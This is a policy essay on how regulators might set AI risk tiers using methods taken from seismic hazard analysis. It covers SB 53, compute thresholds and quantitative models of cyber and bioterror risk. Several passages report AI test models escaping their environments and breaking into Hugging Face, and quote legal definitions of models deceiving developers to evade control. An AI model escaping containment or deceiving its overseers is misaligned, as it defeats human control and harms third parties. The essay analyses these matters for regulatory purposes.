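Anthropic has favoured a lower compute threshold than California's since June 2026. Its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal legislation, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). The company adds that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

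A year earlier, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had mentioned revenue of about $100 million, or spending of about $1 billion, as example thresholds from internal discussions, and had asked start-ups for their views. The spending figure has stayed the same since then, while the revenue figure has risen fivefold. Both are meant to identify companies that can afford to comply, which is a legitimate aim but different from identifying dangerous models.

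David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the compute figure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models and would therefore burden smaller developers with costs that large laboratories can easily absorb. When a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October, he had similarly predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language.

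If the bill keeps both of the framework's conditions, it won't cover a start-up that has neither $500 million in AI revenue nor a billion-dollar research budget, however much compute the start-up uses. That answers most of the objection as it applies today, but Sacks has a stronger case when he says "eventually". More companies pass fixed dollar thresholds as an industry grows, and 10²⁵ FLOP will become cheaper, so without regular revision the law could cover many more firms than its drafters had in mind.

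His comparison with 10²⁷ is less persuasive after McCandlish's disclosure. Some of the largest models may reach that figure, but a threshold near it would miss most of the Claude models of 2026. Sacks wants rules to apply only to companies at the true frontier, but compute no longer reliably identifies them.

The two sides also lack a common measure. Sacks argues from the cost of compliance, and Anthropic from the danger of leaving capable models out. Neither has estimated how much expected harm comes from models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Such an estimate would let them compare the danger with the cost, even if it were uncertain by a factor of ten.

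### The Hugging Face break-in and the limits of SB 53

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI made its own incident public. According to Constantin, OpenAI's incident triggered none of the disclosure or enforcement rules in SB 53.

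The compute line was not the reason that officials gave. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that in the state's view the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), and death or injury results
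- a catastrophic risk, in the law's sense, materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A break-in that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage does not meet the first three. The fourth comes closest, but it requires deception of the developer and evidence of increased catastrophic risk, so unauthorised access to another company's systems is not enough on its own.

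There is also a gap in timing, because much of what SB 53 requires for an individual model is due at release, and these models were still being tested. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 as a bill, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Wiener told Pho that the state should have kept to his original, broader bill.

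SB 53's reporting threshold excludes much of the data that would help estimate probabilities. Seismologists estimate the rate of great earthquakes largely from the many small ones, which they record whether or not they cause damage. The law mostly requires reports of severe AI incidents, the equivalent of great earthquakes. Escapes that did little damage are far more numerous, and in 2026 the public learned of them mainly because companies chose to disclose them.

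### California's November 2026 proposals

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, and the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November and proposes a much wider scope. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes baseline standards that the state would set and "all AI companies" would have to follow. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at deployment, which would close the timing gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need a verified way to shut down their models. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

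The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January 2027 to implement them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

A standard for all AI companies would make the compute threshold less important, since a developer just below 10²⁶ FLOP would also have obligations. Tiers would still be needed, because a three-person firm that adapts somebody else's model can hardly face the same testing as OpenAI. Seismic codes also cover every building, but they set no requirements for those in Category A. California would need a measure to decide which developers belong in its lowest category, and the Claude figures suggest that training compute alone will not be enough.

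## Defining the event, the period and the thing to be mapped

If California wanted to derive its lowest category from a probability of harm, officials would first have to specify how large the harm is, over what period, compared with what, and from which model or company. Without those details, "a 1% chance of an AI disaster" has no definite meaning.

### The event and its size

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a convenient place to start, because it is already law and it includes a size: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Under the full text, of which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy, the model must also do one of three things:

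- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

With those limits as the exceedance level, a regulator would have to estimate the yearly rate of incidents above either one.

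The definition leaves out a lot. If a gang used a model to shut down hospitals, with a human directing each step, the attack would seem to fall outside the second category. A thousand thefts of $2 million each would not count, because each is a separate incident and too small on its own. Falling share prices do not count as damage either, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A regulator could widen the list, but each addition would need its own estimate.

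A single level also treats 60 deaths and 600,000 deaths alike. Seismologists avoid this problem by calculating the whole hazard curve, and an AI regulator could likewise ask for the yearly rates of incidents with more than 50, 5,000 and 500,000 deaths. Property damage would need a separate curve, unless the regulator accepts SB 53's implied exchange rate of about $20 million per casualty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that regulators in other industries often set separate limits for different numbers of deaths.

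The regulator also needs a rule for causation. Koessler and colleagues start from the "but-for" test in law, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. They suggest counting only direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but not the loss of jobs to AI. But the test fails if an attacker uses two models and either would have been enough, because neither then counts as a cause. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" avoids that result but is vaguer.

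### The period

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want models of AI risk to produce the probability that a system exceeds a stated level of harm within a stated period. This is an exceedance probability, as in seismic hazard analysis. The period could be a year, a model's time in service or a number of uses.

A limit per use suits accidents such as bad medical advice, which become more common as people hold more conversations, but not weapons attacks, whose number depends on how many people want to carry one out. Per-use limits also become too small to test. For a model that handles a billion conversations a day, one catastrophe in 10,000 years is one in about 3.7 million billion conversations.

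A risk limit that covers each model's time in service gives every new model a fresh allowance. A developer that replaces its model every four months, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from each model, creates a risk of about 0.3% a year. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may never leave service. It is also unclear when service begins. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that an aircraft becomes dangerous when it starts flying, whereas an AI model can cause harm during training. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face.

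A year avoids most of these problems, and Koessler and colleagues think 12 months would fit the business cycle. But they caution that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a forecast for the 12 months after a model's release would miss it. The regulator could count each incident in the year it happens, whenever the model came out. Estimates for a new model would then have to cover later years too.

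### Absolute or marginal risk

The absolute risk of a biological attack includes attacks that would happen without AI, and the marginal risk is the part that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They would express it as a difference in probability rather than a percentage increase. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so raising both death tolls by 5% would add many more deaths from heart attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that there is no earlier rate to subtract when the risk is an AI system escaping human control.

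Marginal risk is measured against a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four in use: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. The last two change as new models are released. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. If each release is allowed to raise the risk by 10% over that of the models already available, 24 releases could raise it almost tenfold.

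Developers have a serious argument for comparing themselves with competitors, because stricter safeguards may stop nobody if an attacker can switch to an equally capable model with weaker ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to open releases that only reproduce abilities already widely available at low cost, although it adds that users can later remove a model's protections. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' policies referred to competitors' models in some form. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI stayed stricter than the rival.

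The argument assumes that attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions. Accidents are a separate problem because they increase with the number of people using poorly protected models, whoever makes those models.

In *marginal risk is bs*, David Scott Krueger objects to judging AI developers by marginal risk. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, he writes, the total rises by 10%. A reader replied with an example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then, and the first to succeed determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, so it would look almost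 harmless if judged by marginal risk alone.

A fixed baseline without modern AI is therefore better for setting tiers. It excludes attacks that would have happened anyway but doesn't excuse a developer because its rivals' models are also dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a pre-AI baseline, and SB 53 contains something close to one. The law disregards information from a model if people can get substantially the same information from a public source "other than a foundation model", so information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot still counts. This baseline becomes harder to observe as AI spreads. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to measure it in experiments with recruited participants.

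### What takes the place of a location

A seismic map shows the hazard at each location. An AI regulator could instead estimate the risk for each model, deployment, developer or country.

Existing AI tiers mostly classify models, which are easy to name and count. But a model that can run commands on a company's network is more dangerous than the same model answering homework questions. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, treats risk as changing with deployment conditions. Jackson and colleagues likewise prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces.

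Assessing each deployment would capture these differences, but there are many deployments, and companies build on one another's models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard way to list such dependencies or to divide responsibility among the companies. A figure for each developer would be simpler to enforce and could include internal use, but one dangerous model could go unnoticed among several harmless ones.

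A map by country would most closely resemble a seismic hazard map. It could show how often hospitals and power companies in each country should expect AI-assisted attacks of a given strength, and how well they need to defend themselves. That would be useful to them, but it would not assign any AI model to a tier.

The most workable unit to map is probably a model in a particular type of deployment, with totals for each developer. A regulator could arrange these units in a grid, with capability on one axis and access on the other, from staff only to open download. USGS can draw contours because neighbouring places usually have similar hazards. Models with similar test scores may have different hazards, so the regulator would have less reason to estimate an empty cell from the cells around it.

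With that unit, the parts of the seismic procedure correspond to AI roughly as follows.

| Seismic design | AI counterpart | Where the match breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site | A model in a particular deployment, with its tools and users | A building stays where it is, but a developer can change a deployment in a day and run thousands of copies |
| Shaking | Attempts to cause harm with the model, and harmful actions by the model itself | There is no common unit like g, and a more capable model makes stronger attempts possible |
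| Fragility | The chance that safeguards and outside defences fail against an attempt of a given strength | Attackers look for the weakest point, and earthquakes do not |
| Building use | The model's purpose, and how many people could suffer if it fails | An architect knows whether a building will be a hospital, but a general-purpose model has uses its developer never planned |
| Collapse | An incident above the chosen level of loss | A collapse mainly harms people in or near the building, while an AI incident can harm people anywhere |

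### The model as part of the source

An office block in San Francisco has no effect on the San Andreas fault, so its engineer takes the earthquakes as given and designs the building to withstand them. Earthquakes caused by industry are a partial exception. An AI model, by contrast, is part of the source of the hazard, because it can enable attacks that people could not otherwise attempt, and it may also cause harm on its own.

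Nuclear plants, dams and aircraft are closer to AI in this respect. A reactor contains the radioactive material that would harm its neighbours, and a dam holds back the water that would flood the valley. Their engineers must ask how the system itself could cause a disaster, as well as what might hit it from outside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues take as an inspiration, broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller failures, assigned each a probability and combined them. This method requires engineers to know most of the ways a plant can fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can list in advance the ways a general-purpose AI system could fail.

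Since the model is part of the source, its developer can lower the hazard as well as strengthen the defences. In a simplified form,

λ = n × p

where n is the yearly number of serious attempts that the model makes possible, p is the chance that an attempt gets through every defence, and λ is the yearly rate of catastrophes. With four attempts a year and a 0.5% chance of success, λ is 0.02, or one catastrophe in 50 years on average. Better filters might cut p to a quarter. Removing dangerous material from the training data, or restricting access, might cut n to a quarter. Either would reduce λ to 0.005, or one in 200 years. An architect can only reduce p. For AI, n may matter more, since *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes capability as the main thing developers can vary, given how few safeguards work against the worst outcomes.

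### Sharing one limit among many models

An office worker faces the risk of their office building collapsing, and a new tower across town does not increase that risk. The building code can therefore limit the collapse risk of each building without counting the buildings. With AI, a person faces the combined risk from every powerful model, including those they have never used. Even a strict limit on the risk from each model does not cap that total, because the number of models can grow.

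Total risk needs its own limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk from AI that society will accept, and treats it as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. American rocket launches offer a precedent. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulators then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which was about the same overall and simpler to administer.

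Suppose a legislature accepts a 1% chance per year of an incident above SB 53's level from all frontier models combined. The figure is only for illustration. It corresponds to a yearly rate of about 0.01. The regulator reserves 0.002 for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall them, and divides the remaining 0.008 equally among ten new models. Each gets 0.0008, or one incident in 1,250 years. If the regulator had instead allowed each of the ten a 1% chance, the chance of at least one incident in a year would have been

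1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

provided the models fail independently.

Giving each model an equal share would encourage developers to split one product into two to get a second share. The regulator could instead divide the 0.008 among developers. Four developers would get 0.002 each, which they could use for one powerful model or divide among several. If four more companies entered the market, each share would fall to 0.001, and a model that met its limit in January might exceed it in June without having changed. The regulator could keep a reserve for newcomers, but this would leave less for existing developers. Seismic codes offer no guidance here, because a new building does not reduce the risk allowed for its neighbours.

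### Copied weights and shared flaws

The 9.6% figure assumes that models fail independently. But models often share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so one flaw can affect many of them. This doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes them more likely to happen together.

Suppose ten models each have a 1% chance per year of a failure that seriously injures 20 people. If the failures are independent, they are separate incidents and none reaches SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people. If all ten share a flaw and one attacker exploits it everywhere in a single attack, the estimate for each model is still 1%, but there is now a 1% chance per year of one incident that seriously injures 200 people, which is above the threshold.

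Shared flaws also weaken layered defences. If a model behaves dangerously in 1% of tests and a second model independently misses 1% of dangerous behaviour, one test in 10,000 ends in an undetected failure. The figure could be close to one in 100 if the second model is a copy with the same blind spots.

Experiments suggest that independence is a poor assumption. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies are more varied, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs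 for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. These failures were in forecasting and programming, so they are only indirect evidence of how often dangerous failures would coincide.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) challenges such measurements. It shows that the excess agreement between models can almost disappear, depending on how the analyst defines independence and which models and questions are included. Two models may miss the same question because it is hard. That matters a lot for explaining why models agree, but less for a regulator estimating the total risk, because two models defeated by one attack fail together whether they share a flaw or the attack is just effective. The regulator could give all copies of the same weights a single share of the limit, and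 test whether attacks that work on one model also work on others before treating the models as independent.

### The objection that AI is too new

At a workshop that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held during the AI Action Summit, experts warned against copying the numerical limits used in nuclear power and aviation, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They said frontier AI is new and constantly changing, has little data on past incidents, and has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

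The *Reactor Safety Study* is a good answer to the point about novelty, because it worked from smaller failures and so did not need a long record of catastrophes. The nuclear comparison is much weaker on change and generality, because a reactor has one purpose and a design that engineers can inspect, and it does not acquire new abilities every few months.

Defining the event more narrowly makes an AI model's generality easier to handle. SB 53's three categories give analysts a list to work through, instead of everything a model might do. But analysts can't be sure they have found every route to harm within a category, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A reliable lower bound above the limit shows that a model is too dangerous for its tier, but one below the limit doesn't show that the model is safe enough, because uncounted routes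 could bring the total probability above the limit.

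## Estimating how likely AI-caused harm is

Once a regulator has chosen an event, a period and a baseline, it needs a hazard curve, which gives a yearly rate for each level of loss. Seismologists calculate theirs by adding up the rates from different earthquake sources. For AI, analysts can add up the rates from different scenarios, each leading from a model's capability to harm to people.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) collects tools for estimating the likelihood of harm, mostly from older industries such as nuclear power. It divides the work into scenario building, which sets out the causal steps, and risk estimation, which attaches numbers to them. Touzet and colleagues think most AI research does only one of the two. They also argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A score of 60%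 on a hacking test, for example, doesn't measure how much harm to expect or over what period.

### From a scenario to a hazard curve

In a hypothetical scenario, criminals use an AI model to shut down a large company's computers and demand a ransom. An analyst draws an event tree, which starts from an initiating event (here, an attempted attack) and branches at each later step according to whether that step succeeds. A fault tree works backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

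Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year. In 20% of them they get into the network, in 50% of those they gain an administrator's powers, in 20% of those they reach the systems the company cannot work without, and in 5% of those they shut the systems down before anyone stops them. Each percentage is conditional on success at the step before, so the analyst can multiply them:

200 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year

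That is one successful attack every five years on average. The analyst then estimates how the losses from successful attacks vary.

| Loss exceeded | Share of successful attacks | Yearly rate | Return period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 50% | 0.1 | 10 years |
| $1 billion | 10% | 0.02 | 50 years |
| $10 billion | 1% | 0.002 | 500 years |

These are three points on the hazard curve for one scenario. The analyst repeats the work for other scenarios and adds up the rates at each level of loss. To find the marginal risk, the analyst does all of this twice, once with AI and once without, and subtracts the second result from the first.

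The 5% success rate for the last step is only an estimate, so the analyst gives each input a probability distribution. For the last step, this might be a best guess of 5% with a 90% chance that the true value lies between 1% and 15%. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value for every input, calculates the hazard curve, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the curves corresponds to the weighted mean that seismologists take over a logic tree, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. Touzet and colleagues recommend simulation partly because data on AI are scarce. Simulation cannot replace the missing data, but its results reflect the experts' uncertainty about the inputs.

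As in seismology, the analyst should include chance variation in losses within each curve and show uncertainty about the 5% by moving the whole curve up or down. If the two are mixed, nobody can tell how much of the spread further research might remove.

### Stages that rise and fall together

Conditional probabilities take care of one kind of dependence, in which success at one step makes the next step easier. The analyst's errors can also be connected. Suppose each of the four percentages in the example could really be half as high again or only half as high, with equal odds. If they vary independently, the average rate remains 0.2 a year. But if all four depend on how capable the AI model is, they rise or fall together, and the average becomes

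0.2 × (1.5⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.51 a year

The return period of a billion-dollar loss drops from 50 years to about 20, although the best guess for each step is the same as before.

A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. Arrows from "model capability" to each of the four steps make the steps' probabilities rise and fall together. When the analyst enters a new test result, the computer updates the probabilities that depend on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks for judging when a cyber threat has crossed a limit, and uses phishing as its case study.

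The tables grow quickly, though. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows. Ordinary Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they do not directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that five inputs form ten pairs that might be correlated, while ten inputs form 45. They cite the difficulty of estimating so many correlations as a reason to keep risk models small. Most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, even though an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the ransomware example, assuming independence understates the risk by more than half, which could lead someone to set a limit that is too lenient.

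Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, do without precise probabilities. Their assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and combine the results in a report card. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the framework has ten risk levels and suggests calculating likelihood as a product:

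P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they widen when multiplied. If the first factor lies between 10% and 100%, and the other two each lie between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in 100,000 and one in 100. A regulator could use a range that wide to decide which risks to study first, but not to check whether a model meets a limit of one incident in 1,250 years.

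### Cybercrime models built on test scores

The most detailed published attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a major state. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. It splits the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. The baseline figures come from a time when criminals made little use of AI.

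The estimates of how likely attackers are to succeed with AI's help use two tests. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each listed with the fastest human team's time. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert imagines an AI that can solve a particular task and everything easier, then estimates how likely attackers would be to complete a given step with its help. Repeating this for five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating test score to probability. SaferAI had earlier tried the idea on a single factor, the chance that a criminal group succeeds with malware, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

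SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the larger study, and nine took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a low value, a high value and a stated confidence. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts and asked one person to look for implausible answers.

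In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected yearly damage was higher than the baseline with the best AI of late 2025, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, 2025's AI seemed to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers. The experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the long upper tail and so lowered the average. Because of this second effect, the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders those attackers.

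In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger for the human experts. The human experts' average also lay above the middle half of the simulated results, because a few very high draws raised it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and the gap between the two groups is enough to justify that advice.

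By July 2026, the leading models could solve about 93% of Cybench, so its scores no longer distinguished them well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced it with a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In 2024, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, though with a smaller computing budget than later models had. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. These direct measurements are useful, but ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Models also do better when testers let them run for longer.

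Anterola and colleagues start from worldwide cyber damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate how much a model like Mythos Preview would add, then multiply that by a factor for how widely the developer releases it. Keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would require limiting effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows, which implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year. Apart from the $500 billion, most of the inputs are the team's illustrative guesses.

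Both studies express risk as expected yearly damage, which is the area under a hazard curve. Curves of very different shapes can have the same area. An extra $67 billion a year could come from a million thefts of $67,000 each, all far below SB 53's billion-dollar limit for a single incident, or from one $670 billion disaster every ten years. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that comparing their yearly total with that limit is loose. A regulator who wanted to base tiers on the probability of exceeding a given loss would also have to ask such teams for the distribution of losses per incident.

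### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a simpler model of a narrower danger, that of a lone attacker or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its six parameters include how many people have relevant training, how many of them would attempt an attack, how often an attack would turn into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti estimated these parameters from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, forecasts and interviews.

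He then assumed that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. This raised his estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Since he gave each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the central estimates imply about one attack every 130 years without AI's help and one every 20 years with it. He estimated that the help would cause an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, and noted that this would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

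Righetti's figures are enough to draw a crude hazard curve. He estimates 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. If that range describes variation between epidemics, and not just uncertainty about their average size, then 95% of them would kill more than 100,000 people, half would kill more than 2.5 million and 5% would kill more than 10 million. At one epidemic per 100 years, the return periods for those three levels are about 105, 200 and 2,000 years. Without AI help, epidemics exceeding each level would be six to seven times rarer.

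In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected overall forecasts instead. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%, and 1.5% assuming that AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

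The study also covered safeguards, but in a different scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The median in that scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The baseline for the 0.4% is therefore 1.25%, not 1.5%.

Most participants expected AI to reach the virology score after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. That should have provided a test of the 1.5% forecast. The institute later surveyed another 77 people about nearly the same event for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Their median for 2028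 was again 0.3% rather than 1.5%. The two panels were different, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it casts doubt on using a forecast like "if models reach this score, the risk is 1.5%" to set a tier boundary in advance.

| Who estimated | Event | Yearly chance | Yearly chance if AI gains a stated ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One analyst, with a six-parameter model | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% |
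| His reviewers (6 experts, 5 superforecasters) | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 77 superforecasters and experts | The same, or over $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The medians are close, considering that the first two rows leave out laboratory accidents and attacks by states. But the estimates are not independent, because Righetti co-wrote the institute's study and the institute helped run the survey of his reviewers. Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply their method to biology, but concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number.

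### From small incidents to large ones

Jackson and colleagues observe that no AI-caused catastrophe of the kind these models describe has happened yet, but this is weak evidence about the rate. If catastrophes arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of none in the four years since ChatGPT's release is exp(−4λ), which drops below 5% only when λ is above 0.75. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above an average of three catastrophes every four years.

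Seismologists facing a short record use the small earthquakes. An analyst could try the same with AI incidents by fitting a power law to their losses:

N(x) = N₀ × (x / x₀)^(−α)

Here N(x) is the yearly number of incidents with a loss above x, N₀ is the number above some smaller loss x₀, and α corresponds to b in the Gutenberg–Richter relation. A low α means a heavy tail, in which very large losses are relatively common.

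Suppose 40 incidents in a year each cost more than $1 million. If α is 1, incidents above $1 billion are a thousand times rarer than those above $1 million, which gives 0.04 a year, or one in 25 years. If α is 0.7, the rate is one in about three years, and if it is 1.3, one in about 200 years. Forty incidents determine α only to within about 0.3, so the same data are compatible with all three rates. With 400 incidents, the uncertainty in α would shrink to about 0.1, and the estimated rate would be accurate to within a factor of two. That alone would make incident reports worth collecting, provided the power law holds.

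Heavy tails make expected damage harder to estimate than exceedance rates. When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum. With α at 0.7 and losses starting at $1 million, a maximum of $10 billion gives an average of about $35 million per incident, while a maximum of $1 trillion gives about $145 million. The rate of losses above $1 billion changes much less. Seismologists also have to choose a maximum magnitude, but they can use the lengths of faults and the physics of rupture to guide the choice. Nobody has a similar basis for estimating the largest possible AI disaster. This is a good argument for defining tiers by how often losses exceed a stated level rather than by expected harm.

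The extrapolation also works only if small and large events come from the same process. Magnitude 5 and magnitude 8 earthquakes are both slips on faults, and geologists can check the predicted rate of the larger ones by digging trenches. A chatbot giving bad medical advice has almost nothing in common with an engineered epidemic, and a thousand such cases would not help estimate the rate of epidemics. A single curve through all AI incidents would therefore be meaningless, even if it fitted the data well.

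Using small incidents to estimate the likelihood of large ones makes more sense within one family of incidents. Small and large ransomware attacks go through many of the same steps. The same is probably true of minor and serious cases of a model escaping its test environment, as happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July 2026. If developers recorded every attempt, including failed ones, an analyst could count how many got past the first barrier, how many of those got past the second, and so on. Those counts would provide probabilities for the early branches of an event tree. Only the later branches, such as a model causing lasting damage after it escapes, would still depend on judgement.

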